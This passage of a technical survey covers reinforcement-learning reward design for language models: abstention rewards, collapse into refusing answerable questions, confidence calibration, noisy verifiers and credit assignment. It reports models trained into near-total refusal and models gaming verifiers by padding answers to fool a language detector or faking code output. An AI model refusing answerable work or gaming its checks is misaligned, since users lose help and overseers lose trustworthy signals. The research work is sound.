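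The proposal concerns how people score finished models, but several groups have since used the same scores as a training reward.

### A reward with three values

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with GRPO and a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared this with a two-valued reward that also gave −1 for abstaining. The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, without documents to consult.

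| Version of the model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Trained with two values | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Trained with three values | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The two-valued reward eliminated abstention because it penalised "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer, while a guess could still be right. Compared with the untrained model, the three-valued reward cut errors by more than half and right answers by only about one percentage point. The gain was larger when the model could consult retrieved documents. With retrieval on CRAG, one of the four benchmarks, errors fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

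Comparing responses within a group helps the three-valued reward adapt to each question. Abstaining has a positive advantage when the group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, but tends to score below the group's average when there are also right answers. Wei and colleagues found that abstention rose during training in groups with no right answer and fell in groups that had one.

Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B came close to total refusal on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, where it ended up abstaining about 91% of the time. Its errors fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, so most of those abstentions were justified, but its correct answers also fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

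### How training can drift towards refusing everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues, in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show how such a reward can silence a model even on questions it reliably gets right. They treat the model as first choosing whether to answer, then answering. Let P be the probability of choosing to answer and v its log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), which is the quantity that training adjusts. If an answer would be right with probability q, answering earns an average of

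$$m = (1 + \lambda)q - \lambda$$

The expected reward is therefore Pm, and the KL anchor subtracts β times the divergence from the starting model. The combined push on v is

$$P(1-P)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

where v₀ is the starting model's log-odds. The first term in the brackets comes from the reward, and the second is the anchor's pull back towards the starting model. The factor P(1 − P) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and close to zero when it almost never answers.

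The table covers a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, with λ = 4.5, β = 0.01 and a starting model that answers 88% of the time. Answering earns an average reward of 0.725, so both forces push towards answering.

| Chance of answering, P | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.0038 |
| 0.01 | 0.0072 | 0.00065 |
| 0.001 | 0.00072 | 0.00009 |

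When a model rarely answers, it rarely receives the reward for answering, so that reward does less to encourage answers. The KL penalty also does less to keep the policy close to the reference model, because the KL divergence is an average over the policy's current outputs, and answers it no longer gives contribute almost nothing.

These forces can be too weak to restore the model's willingness to answer the easy question, which the hard questions reduced. Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard, with a 25% chance of a right answer, and 20% are easy, with a 95% chance. At λ = 4.5, answering earns −3.125 on average for a hard question and 0.725 for an easy one. A change that makes the model more willing to answer every question therefore has an average effect of 0.8 × (−3.125) + 0.2 × 0.725, or −2.355, so training makes the model less willing to answer easy questions along with hard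 ones.

The reward curve looks healthy during this collapse. A model that answers everything averages −2.355 per question, one that answers nothing averages 0, and the best policy, which answers only the easy questions, averages +0.145. Going from answering everything to answering nothing therefore raises the mean reward 94% of the way to the best policy's. Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. Each halving of the loss takes about as long as all the training before it, so the curve flattens much as it would in a run that is nearly finished.

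The anchor also can't penalise silence enough to rule it out. For a model that starts by answering 88% of the time, never answering has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, which gives a penalty of only 0.021 at β = 0.01. Adding a bonus for varied actions doesn't help, because the same factor shrinks its effect. The reversed divergence, which standard training doesn't use, would help in theory. It averages over the starting model's outputs, which are mostly answers, so the penalty grows without limit as the policy stops answering.

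### The three conditions

The collapse can happen only if answering every question would lose score on average, which means the model's mean accuracy on the training questions is below the break-even point of 82% at λ = 4.5 or 50% at λ = 1. This may be common on hard questions. Che and colleagues point to AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero.

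The questions must also share a bounded readout, meaning that the model decides whether to answer each one using the same internal signal, which has a fixed range, such as a confidence between 0 and 1. If each question had its own log-odds, training would find the right decision for nearly all of them. With a shared signal, the model must weight the signal very heavily before it can answer easy questions and refuse hard ones. In Che and colleagues' analysis, that weight grows only with the logarithm of training time, so recovery is possible but can take exponentially long.

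The third condition is that the policy chooses whether to abstain during training. If the model always has to answer, neither its probability of answering nor the learning signal can shrink. In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of the three conditions prevents the collapse.

In simulations with a penalty of λ = 4.5 and a strong internal signal, the best policy would answer 46.9% of questions, but the trained policy answered none. At λ = 1, the same simulated model had a mean accuracy above the break-even point and didn't collapse into always abstaining.

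### What group normalisation does to the threshold

In the earlier example of a group of two attempts, group normalisation moved the break-even point to 50% whatever the penalty. The same happens in larger groups when answers are rare, because a group of G attempts then seldom contains more than one. The average advantage of a lone answer is

$$(2q - 1)\sqrt{G - 1}$$

This is positive whenever q is above 1/2. So at λ = 4.5, where the intended threshold is 82%, training encourages the model to answer a question it gets right only 70% of the time.

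Once the model answers such questions more often, some groups contain several answers, and the size of the penalty matters again. The two effects balance when the model answers about once in every G attempts, where G is the group size. Group size therefore largely determines how often the model abstains on questions between the two thresholds. Che and colleagues tested this by training only a small decision module on top of a frozen language model. When answers were rare, the push per answer was the same at penalties of 1, 4 and 9.

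Normalisation doesn't prevent the collapse in the earlier example. Mean accuracy there is 39%, below even the lower threshold, so the average update still favours abstaining.

Some training methods discard groups whose rewards are all equal and sample new ones. At an answer rate of 0.1%, such a filter would discard about 99% of groups of eight because they contain only abstentions. Che and colleagues prove that filtering leaves the reward's expected effect on the policy per rollout unchanged, so filtering can't repair the collapse. It also weakens the anchor, because the anchor acts once per update and each update now uses many more rollouts.

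### The collapse in real language models

Che and colleagues then trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on short trivia questions. As in the example, the model usually got 80% of these questions wrong, while the other 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. It had to start each reply with one of two words, one that began an answer and one that ended the reply as a refusal, so the researchers could read off the exact probability of answering. They also left out group normalisation, so it couldn't have caused the collapse.

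On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. By update 8,000, it was at most 0.00002. When the model was forced to answer, 94–97% of its answers were right throughout, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

Three control runs removed the hard questions' influence on the reward update but kept everything else the same, including those questions' part in the KL anchor. The median probability of answering easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three. This is strong evidence that the hard questions' influence on the reward update caused the model to stop answering easy ones. At the end of training, the size of the reward gradient was 0 in the collapsed runs and 108 in a control run. The anchor's gradient in the collapsed runs was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

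A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten updates. Before training, this model answered only 51% of the questions it could answer when given the option to abstain, so the collapse doesn't require an overconfident starting model. It abstained on almost every question for about 6,000 updates, then recovered between updates 6,310 and 7,943. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still declined many questions it could answer.

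### Why TruthRL did not collapse

Che and colleagues give several reasons why their result doesn't contradict TruthRL. TruthRL used λ = 1, where the intended threshold is 50%, so group normalisation couldn't distort it. Its training questions may also have been easy enough that answering all of them gained points, especially with retrieved documents. And if answering everything did lose points, their theory predicts that reward would rise over an ordinary training run during a collapse.

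Wei and colleagues' figures cast some doubt on the point about easy questions. Without documents, the Llama model that always answered was right only 36.7% of the time, below the 50% needed to break even at λ = 1. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, always answering would have earned a negative average score in training too. Yet the model trained with the three-valued reward still answered about half the time.

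The format of the refusal may explain more. TruthRL's models can write "I don't know" anywhere in a reply, including after some reasoning, whereas Che and colleagues' models had to choose between answering and refusing at the first word. Che and colleagues say they haven't tested free-form refusals. Their language-model experiments also used only one family of models and short questions, and the training mix was built so that answering everything would lose points. The experiments show that the collapse can happen very quickly, but not how often it would happen in ordinary training.

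### Training confidence and applying the threshold later

Che and colleagues solve this by removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. After training, the system shows the answer only if c is above a chosen threshold.

The training score for confidence is based on the Brier penalty, the squared difference between the reported confidence c and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). If a model is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7, the penalty is 0.09 when it is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, averaging 0.21. The average would be 0.30 if it reported 1.0 and 0.25 if it reported 0.5, so the honest report is best. Raising c changes the expected score at a rate of 2(q − c), where q is the probability of a right answer. When q is 0.95, that rate is 1.9 at c = 0, so training strongly discourages a needlessly low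 report.

The Brier penalty alone would encourage bad answers to hard questions. If the model has a 30% chance of being right and reports a confidence of 0.3, its average penalty is 0.21. It could avoid the penalty by writing nonsense and reporting 0. The reward therefore also needs a bonus for correctness, weighted by α.

| Behaviour on a question with a 30% chance | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
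| Best attempt, reports 0.3 | −0.21 | +0.09 | +0.39 |
| Nonsense, reports 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) had already combined a correctness reward with an equally weighted Brier penalty. Its theorem also holds for other scoring rules that reward honest reports, but only if they are bounded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the unbounded logarithmic score fails because a model can reduce its penalty by giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. On the 30% question, an honest report has an average logarithmic penalty of 0.61, which exceeds the average correctness reward of 0.3, so the model again scores higher by giving a wrong answer with almost no confidence.

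Che and colleagues argue that α should be above 1. At exactly 1, a model that always gets a question wrong and reports zero confidence receives no gradient toward improving, even though improving would increase its reward.

With α = 2 and the same mix of questions, neither model abstained on everything. The 1.5B model's coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7B model, again in a single run, reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier penalty of 0.05.

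If the accuracy and Brier figures cover the same questions, they show that the model's confidence was about right on average, but not that it separated questions the model knew from those it didn't. A model that reported 0.69 confidence on every question and was right 69% of the time would have a Brier penalty of 0.21, and the same calculation for 94% gives 0.06. The researchers used a small added component to read confidence from the model's internal state. They haven't tested confidence that the model states in words, which may reflect its commitment to an answer more than its chance of being right.

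### Putting the threshold in the prompt

A fixed penalty trains a model for one level of caution, but a medical service and a quiz app may need different levels from the same model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target p alongside the question so that the level can vary. The earlier formula for deriving a penalty from a threshold gives a matching penalty of p/(1 − p).

An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, trained a model this way with GRPO, but the model's error rate barely changed with the target. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the training set-up. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so normalisation removed the effect of the penalty's size, which was the only part of the reward that depended on the target. They therefore stopped dividing by the standard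 deviation when normalising.

The penalties grow without limit as the target approaches 100%, so questions with high targets could dominate the updates and make training unstable. He and colleagues multiplied all the rewards for a given target p by (1 − p)^b. At b = 1, a right answer earns 1 − p and a wrong one loses p, so no penalty can exceed 1. For a 90% target, the rewards are +0.1 and −0.9, which keeps the break-even point at 90%. Because smaller rewards also make abstention harder to learn, they started with b = 0 and raised it steadily to 1 during training.

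With this method, raising the target in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased Qwen3-4B's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. The older method's results hardly changed. But 81% is well short of the 90% target, so the target is useful for adjusting the model's caution but doesn't guarantee its accuracy.

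The model didn't collapse into abstaining on everything, even though abstention is still an action in this method and the largest training penalties were equivalent to λ = 9. This may be because training included many low targets, which would have kept pushing the model to answer. A tenth of the training prompts had a target of zero, where answering can never lower the score.

The approach of He et al. needs no separate rule for deciding when to show an answer. If a model instead reports its confidence, the operator has to choose a threshold for showing answers, but can correct a badly placed one without retraining by checking how often answers at each confidence level are right.

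### Teaching a model to give up

On long reasoning problems, a model may be unable to predict at the start whether it will succeed. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Knowing When to Quit* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models often wrote thousands of words of reasoning and then gave as their answer an expression that didn't equal the target.

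The three-valued reward barely helped Qwen3-8B. After training with it, the model refused only 0.5% of the puzzles, and 99% of its failures were wrong answers instead of refusals. Raising the refusal reward to 0.5 changed almost nothing, probably because the model refused so rarely during training that the reward had little to reinforce. This limits what partial credit for uncertainty can achieve by itself. The same reward worked much better on the larger Qwen3-14B, where only 23% of failures were wrong answers.

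Guan and colleagues therefore supplied the missing refusals. For every failed attempt, they kept the reasoning up to the final answer, replaced the answer with an admission of failure and a short summary of progress, and gave this version a reward of 0. The original failure kept its reward of −1, so the model was trained on a direct comparison of the two endings. With these refusals added, wrong answers fell to 7% of the 8B model's failures and 1% of the 14B model's. Accuracy rose slightly over training, from 59.7% to 61.0% for the 8B model and from 63.3% to 67.3% for the 14B model. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the 8B model's responses became 16% shorter and its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

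They also fine-tuned models on a fixed set of correct solutions and appropriate refusals, with no penalties. This worked reasonably well on Countdown, but on Sudoku, which wasn't in the training data, the 8B model refused 95% of the puzzles and solved none, compared with 47% solved before the fine-tuning. A model can therefore learn to refuse nearly everything from examples alone, without penalties.

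Reinforcement learning with the added refusals carried over to Sudoku much better. The 8B model still solved 46% of the puzzles, and the share of its failures that were wrong answers fell from 89% to 43%. But the 14B model's accuracy fell from 51% to 45% while its refusals rose from 19% to 39% of puzzles, so it probably refused some puzzles it would otherwise have solved.

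## Assigning blame when a failure was partly an accident

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that penalised work deserves its penalty, but in training this is often untrue. A verifier can mark good work as wrong, a server can crash during a sound attempt, and one bad step late in a long task can lead to a penalty on all the good steps before it.

### When the verifier rejects good work

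A false rejection is good work that a verifier marks wrong, and a false acceptance is bad work that it passes. Let a be the share of right answers that the verifier rejects and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. With rewards of +1 and −1, a right answer earns (1 − a) − a on average and a wrong one earns b − (1 − b). The gap between them is

$$(1-2a) - (2b-1) = 2(1-a-b)$$

| False rejections, a | False acceptances, b | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Gap |
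|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| 20% | 2% | +0.6 | −0.96 | 1.56 |
| 5% | 25% | +0.9 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Both rates weaken the signal equally. Replacing the strict checker in the second row with the lenient one in the third removes three quarters of the false rejections but still produces a weaker signal. In the last row, the two rates add up to more than 100%, so training favours wrong answers.

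Rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "180 minutes" where the answer key has "3 hours". *TinyV* (2025) found that the main cause of these errors was ordinary language in the response or the answer key, and added a small language model to catch them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites *TinyV*'s finding that over 38% of the responses a rule-based checker had marked wrong were correct.

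That figure is a share of rejections, while the rate a in the formula is a share of correct responses. If the checker rejects half of all responses and everything it accepts is correct, then 69 of every 100 responses are correct and 19 of those are rejected, so a is about 28%.

Language models used as judges have the opposite weakness, accepting answers they should reject. Cai and colleagues cite false acceptance rates of 35% to 67% for answers that merely open with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

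### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each taken from a real repair to open-source software. A system passes a problem only if its code passes every test, and it never sees the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138.

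The largest group, 35.5% of the audited problems, had tests that were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working repair that uses a different name fails immediately. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide. One problem came from a repair that fixed three bugs, but the problem description covers only one, and models that fixed only that bug failed the tests for the other two.

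The auditors picked problems that a strong model kept failing, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole set. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500 if all the others are sound. The audit also examined a benchmark, not a training reward. But it shows that good tests are hard to write, since three experts had screened each of these problems before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

A narrow test used as a training reward would do the most damage when it is almost impossible to pass. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, the only loss is time. If one attempt happens to guess the function's name, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, even though they may all contain working code. Training would then reward guessing or remembering names. OpenAI found something similar in the benchmark results, where models trained on a problem were more likely to pass because they had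 learned details missing from its description.

### What false rejections do to training

When a verifier's errors fall evenly across answers, they mostly slow learning. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed GRPO with a verifier that rejects each right answer with probability a and accepts each wrong one with probability b. In their model, the direction of learning depends only on the sign of 1 − a − b. If it is positive, the policy takes longer to learn but becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier, whereas accuracy falls towards zero if it is negative. When they trained a small Qwen model to write Python with artificial errors in the rewards, accuracy switched from rising to falling where the formula predicts.

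False rejections especially slow the end of training. In the analysis, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks as 1/t² without false rejections, where t is training time, so a tenfold reduction takes about three times as much total training time. With false rejections, the share shrinks only as 1/t, and the same reduction takes ten times as much. Group normalisation explains the difference. If one of 16 attempts is wrong, it has an advantage of −3.87, but if the verifier also rejects three correct attempts, all four have an advantage of −1.73, so the wrong attempt is penalised no more than the three correct ones.

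Verifiers rarely make errors evenly across right answers. Suppose a checker gives +1 when it accepts an answer and −1 when it rejects one, and it wrongly rejects 5% of right answers that use a standard method and 60% of those that use a valid but unusual one. Right answers then earn +0.9 on average with the standard method and −0.2 with the unusual one. If a tenth of right answers use the unusual method, the overall false rejection rate is only 10.5%, which looks harmless, and right answers on average still score far above wrong ones.

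The damage to the unusual method grows as the policy improves. Early on, if the policy gets 20% of answers right by the standard method and the rest wrong, its average reward is −0.62, so the unusual method still has a positive advantage. Once the policy gets 90% right by the standard method, its average reward is +0.71 and the unusual method's advantage is −0.91. The unusual method's reward of −0.2 is also below the reward of zero for abstaining, so a model that may abstain would do better to do so on problems where only the unusual method works.

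In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested concentrated errors by training two models to add and subtract long decimals. With a perfect verifier, both models improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90%. In one version, the verifier rejected correct answers that used a common mathematical layout. Training took longer, but the models learned to avoid the layout and reached similar accuracy.

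A more extreme verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, and at the start nearly all correct answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to pad its answers with repetitive English words, which caused the language-identification program to misclassify them. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Concentrated false rejections therefore seem to reverse a model's preference for a method without necessarily harming its competence, as long as the model has another acceptable way to reach the right answer. Arithmetic problems nearly always have one. But Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects every answer in a subject, training on that subject can at best plateau.

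False acceptances did more harm in the same experiments. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models began writing code-like text with invented output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. Before loosening a verifier so that it rejects fewer correct answers, a designer should probably check how many wrong answers it would newly accept, and which ones.

### Correcting for a known error rate

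If a designer knows how often the verifier errs, the rewards can be adjusted to cancel the average effect. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do it. With rewards r of 1 and 0, their backward correction replaces r with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - b}{1 - a - b}$$

If a verifier rejects 30% of right answers (a) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (b), an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.17. A right answer then averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0, the same as with a perfect verifier. When both error rates are high, though, the denominator, 1 − a − b, is small and individual rewards vary widely.

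Cai and colleagues' forward correction needs only the false rejection rate, a. It weights an accepted answer by a and a rejected one by a − 1, which here gives +0.3 and −0.7. Right answers are accepted 70% of the time and rejected 30% of the time, so their weights average zero and false rejections do no harm on average. Wrong answers average −0.6. Both corrections improved mathematical reasoning in their tests, and the forward one was more stable under heavy noise.

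Group normalisation would cancel the backward correction, which only shifts and rescales the rewards, so Cai and colleagues insert both corrections after that stage.

To estimate a, the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, they use a small language model to recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. If the checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and the model overturns 10 of 40 sampled rejections, then about 100 of the 400 rejections were false. The estimated rate is 100 out of 700 correct answers, or 14%. This method assumes that the small model is right and that the checker rarely accepts bad work.

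A correction based on the average error rate can't fix errors concentrated on one method. In the earlier example, correcting for the overall rate of 10.5% gives the standard method an average reward of 1.06 and the unusual one 0.45, so training still pushes the model away from the unusual method. Fixing this requires a better checker or a second opinion on every rejection.

### Failures outside the agent's control

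Even a perfect verifier will record a failure when a website times out or a tool breaks. Suppose a careful action succeeds 90% of the time, for a reward of +1, and fails by chance the other 10%, for a reward of −10. The average reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so an agent that does nothing and scores 0 does better than a careful one.

Suppose the agent could also act carelessly, which succeeds 70% of the time. The table compares three rules for applying the penalty, assuming careful and careless conduct can be reliably told apart.

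| Penalty of 10 for | Careful action | Careless action | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure | −0.1 | −2.3 | 0 |
| Careless conduct, whatever the result | +0.9 | −9.3 | 0 |
| Failure after careless conduct | +0.9 | −2.3 | 0 |

The last two rules both restore the careful action's average to +0.9, but checking every action requires a more accurate check on conduct than checking only failures. If the designer checks every action, wrongly flagging 9% of careful ones brings their average back to zero. If the designer checks only after a failure, 90% of the failures that follow careful actions would have to be misjudged to do the same. However, checking only failures leaves careless actions unpenalised when they happen to succeed, so a careless action that fails only 5% of the time would still average +0.45.

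When no one can judge the conduct, allowing a retry helps if accidents are independent, but not if the cause persists, as when a server stays down. If accidents are independent and the penalty applies only after two failures in a row, a careful action succeeds 99% of the time and earns an average reward of +0.89.

Accidental failures bias what a model learns only when they affect some options more than others. If a timeout is equally likely whatever the model does, it adds noise to training but doesn't favour any action. Suppose, however, that a model answers correctly 95% of the time with a search tool and 88% of the time from memory, and that the tool times out on 10% of calls. If a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong answer or timeout earns −1, using the tool averages +0.71 and answering from memory averages +0.76, so training discourages the tool even though it is more accurate when it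 works. Avoiding the tool is the right choice if it will be just as unreliable in use, but if the timeouts come from an overloaded training cluster, the model has learned to avoid a good tool because of a fault that users would never encounter.

### Truncated attempts

Discarding accidental failures is safe only if the agent can't influence which attempts become accidents. Truncation is a difficult case because a language model influences how long its responses are. Trainers cut off responses at a maximum length, which usually removes the final answer, so the attempt counts as a failure. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used variant of GRPO, argues that this can confuse the model by penalising sound reasoning merely for its length.

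One remedy is to mask truncated attempts so that they contribute nothing to the update. On competition mathematics, this made training more stable and improved accuracy. Another is to subtract a length penalty from the reward for correctness. The penalty might rise gradually from 0 at 14,000 words to 1 at a limit of 16,000, so that the model is penalised for length before it reaches the cut-off.

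Masking truncated attempts can backfire because the model partly controls how long its attempts are. Suppose short attempts at a problem always finish and are right 50% of the time, while only 10% of long attempts finish and 80% of those are right. Long attempts are then right only 8% of the time overall, which is much worse than short ones. But if training ignores truncated attempts, long attempts appear to be right 80% of the time and so look better than short ones.

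*EasyPPO* (2026) reports this failure in PPO. The reward collapsed repeatedly when truncated attempts stayed in the training data. When the researchers removed them from both policy and baseline training, the reward on finished attempts rose, but nearly all attempts ended up truncated and the overall reward stayed low.

One remedy is to exclude truncated attempts when training the policy but include them when training the baseline. If half the attempts run too long and score 0, and 60% of the finished ones are correct and score 1, a baseline trained only on finished attempts is 0.6, so finishing has an average advantage of zero. A baseline trained on all attempts is 0.3, which gives finished attempts an average advantage of +0.3 and encourages the model to finish.

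*VL Norm* (2025) tried both of DAPO's remedies with a small model on Countdown, a number puzzle, and neither improved the results. Masking produced the longest answers, probably because overlong answers were no longer penalised. When truncated attempts are masked, it helps to track how many there are, because accuracy on finished answers can rise while the share that finish falls sharply.

### Options dropped after bad luck

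Bad luck can also have a lasting effect on an agent that learns from its own choices. Suppose an agent tries a tool that succeeds 90% of the time, with +1 for success and −1 for failure, so the tool's true average is 0.8. The agent switches permanently to an alternative worth 0.5 if the tool's average so far drops below that. A single failure in the first three tries is enough to cause the switch, so at least 27% of such agents (1 − 0.9³) will abandon the better tool.

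An agent that underrates an option after bad luck stops trying it, and so stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. If it overrates an option after good luck, it keeps choosing that option and soon learns better, so the errors that last are underestimates. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

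An unlucky run of penalties can make a method very rare in a language model's policy, though it doesn't usually remove the method entirely. Training will then seldom have a success to reinforce, as happened with the models that stopped answering. In Rad and colleagues' model, a method whose probability reaches exactly zero can never return. In their analysis, training settles on whichever correct method was most likely at the start, even with a perfect verifier, so a rare method is unlikely to survive much bad luck.

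A week of tool timeouts early in training, before the policy has settled, could do more lasting damage than a week of them near the end. If the policy has stopped using the tool, repairing it won't bring it back into use unless something makes the policy try it again, such as a bonus for varied actions or a set of worked examples.

### Blame spread over a whole attempt

GRPO usually gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, so it penalises the booking agent's nineteen good steps for the server crash. The error is smaller on average than it looks. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Three of the eight attempts include a harmless extra check of the travel dates. The table shows the total advantage given to that check if it has no effect on success.

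| Successes among the three attempts | Probability | Total push on the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | −1.73 |
| 1 | 54% | +0.58 |
| 2 | 11% | +2.89 |

A sound step gets undeserved blame in some groups and undeserved credit in others, and over enough groups these errors average to zero. Blaming every step equally therefore mainly adds noise, which gets worse as attempts get longer and each important decision becomes a smaller part of the whole.

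If trainers update only on failures, no credit from successes offsets the blame. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that groups of attempts with identical outcomes, from which GRPO learns nothing, made up 59–64% of training on ALFWorld's household tasks.

### Pricing errors and charging the steps that contain them

FAULT, the method in that paper, has the model find its own mistakes. After each attempt, the model reads the transcript and the result, then lists errors by type, each with a step number and an exact quotation from that step. A program discards any error whose quotation doesn't appear in the cited step. The model gets no reward or penalty for the diagnosis, so training gives it no direct reason to report fewer errors.

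FAULT then sets a penalty weight for each type of error by comparing attempts at the same task. Types that are more common in failed attempts get larger weights, and types with no link to failure get a weight of zero. The total penalty depends on these weights and on how often the errors occur per step, and the algorithm divides it among the steps that contain errors.

Suppose an agent fails a task after 30 steps, having repeated a search at step 6, an error with a weight of 0.4, and picked up the wrong object at step 12, an error with a weight of 1. The combined error rate is 1.4/30. Multiplying this by a penalty strength of 60 gives a total penalty of 2.8, with 0.8 assigned to step 6, 2 to step 12 and none to the other 28 steps. A success in these tasks earns a reward of 10. FAULT caps the total penalty at 9 so that a successful attempt with many errors still scores above a failed one.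 The cap matters because FAULT penalised 62% of successful attempts for at least one error.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much of the blame for failed attempts fell on wasted steps, which are actions that were correctly written but achieved nothing. FAULT gave these steps 3.67 times the share they would get if blame were spread evenly, while GRPO gave them 0.48 times that share. If a tenth of an attempt's steps were wasted, they would get about 37% of the blame under FAULT and 5% under GRPO.

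The comparison makes FAULT look somewhat better than it should. Evenly spread blame should give GRPO a ratio of 1. GRPO scored lower because both methods also applied a small fixed penalty for invalid actions, and when every attempt fails, only that penalty distinguishes one GRPO step from another. GRPO did better at blaming invalid actions. Its most heavily blamed step was an invalid action in every case, compared with 49% of cases for FAULT.

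In a more general test, another language model marked the decisive mistake in 300 failed attempts. FAULT's most heavily penalised step matched the marked step exactly in 82 attempts. GiGPO, which compares what different attempts did from the same situation, matched it in 21. The marks are uncertain, since a second labelling of 48 attempts agreed to within one step only 75% of the time.

| Method, from the same starting model | ALFWorld success | Search questions |
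|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.6% | 45.7% |
| GiGPO | 80.6% | 46.5% |
| FAULT | 91.0% | 43.8% |

FAULT did clearly better on ALFWorld's household tasks, which take up to 30 steps, and slightly worse on search tasks of at most four steps, where the final result comes soon after whichever step went wrong. The runs also differed in several training details besides how blame was assigned, so the gap on ALFWorld is not all due to assigning blame more accurately.

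FAULT assumes that an error's association with failure reflects how much the error contributes to it. An agent that searches the same cupboard twice may do so because it is already lost, in which case the penalty for repeated searching is too high and the decision that got it lost goes unpunished. The quotation check also does not show that the action was a mistake, only that the agent did what the diagnosis describes.

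### Penalising half the words

*TTPO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains models on mathematics problems with no known answers. It samples 64 attempts at each problem, treats the most common answer as correct, and penalises attempts that disagree with it. When an attempt agrees, the model instead learns to imitate what it would have written if shown the common answer.

On hard competition problems, the common answer was wrong about 85% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that the penalties were still mostly deserved, because even then about 79% of the attempts that disagreed with the common answer were also wrong.

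False rejection rates make this less reassuring. Suppose 24 of 64 attempts share a wrong answer, and of the other 40, about 32 are wrong and 8 are right. Training penalises all eight right attempts but only 32 of the 56 wrong ones. The false rejection rate on that problem is 100% and the false acceptance rate is 43%, so the penalties push the model in the wrong direction even though four in five penalised attempts are wrong. The method still raised a small model's average score from 38.0% to 45.2%. Much of this gain may come from the imitation half of the method, since the penalties have a weight of only 0.1.

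Because TTPO penalises failures without rewarding successes in the same way, nothing offsets the blame on sound steps. It therefore masks half the tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. Each token gets the score

$$s = -\log p \,\times\, (1 - h)$$

Here p is the probability the model gave that token, and h is how uncertain the model was at that point, scaled from 0 to 1. A token with p = 0.9 and h = 0.1 scores 0.09, and one with p = 0.02 and h = 0.2 scores 3.1. Training penalises only the higher-scoring half of the tokens, mostly those where the model was fairly sure of one continuation but wrote another.

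Without the mask, one small model's average over three competitions fell from 44.3% to 41.6%. The mask evidently helps, but it assumes that a model assigns low probability to its own mistakes. If a model assigns high probability to 54 as the answer to 7 × 8, the wrong digit isn't penalised, while a correct step with low probability is. The mask also always keeps the penalty on half the tokens, even if an attempt of 10,000 tokens contains only one mistake.

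### Locating the first mistake

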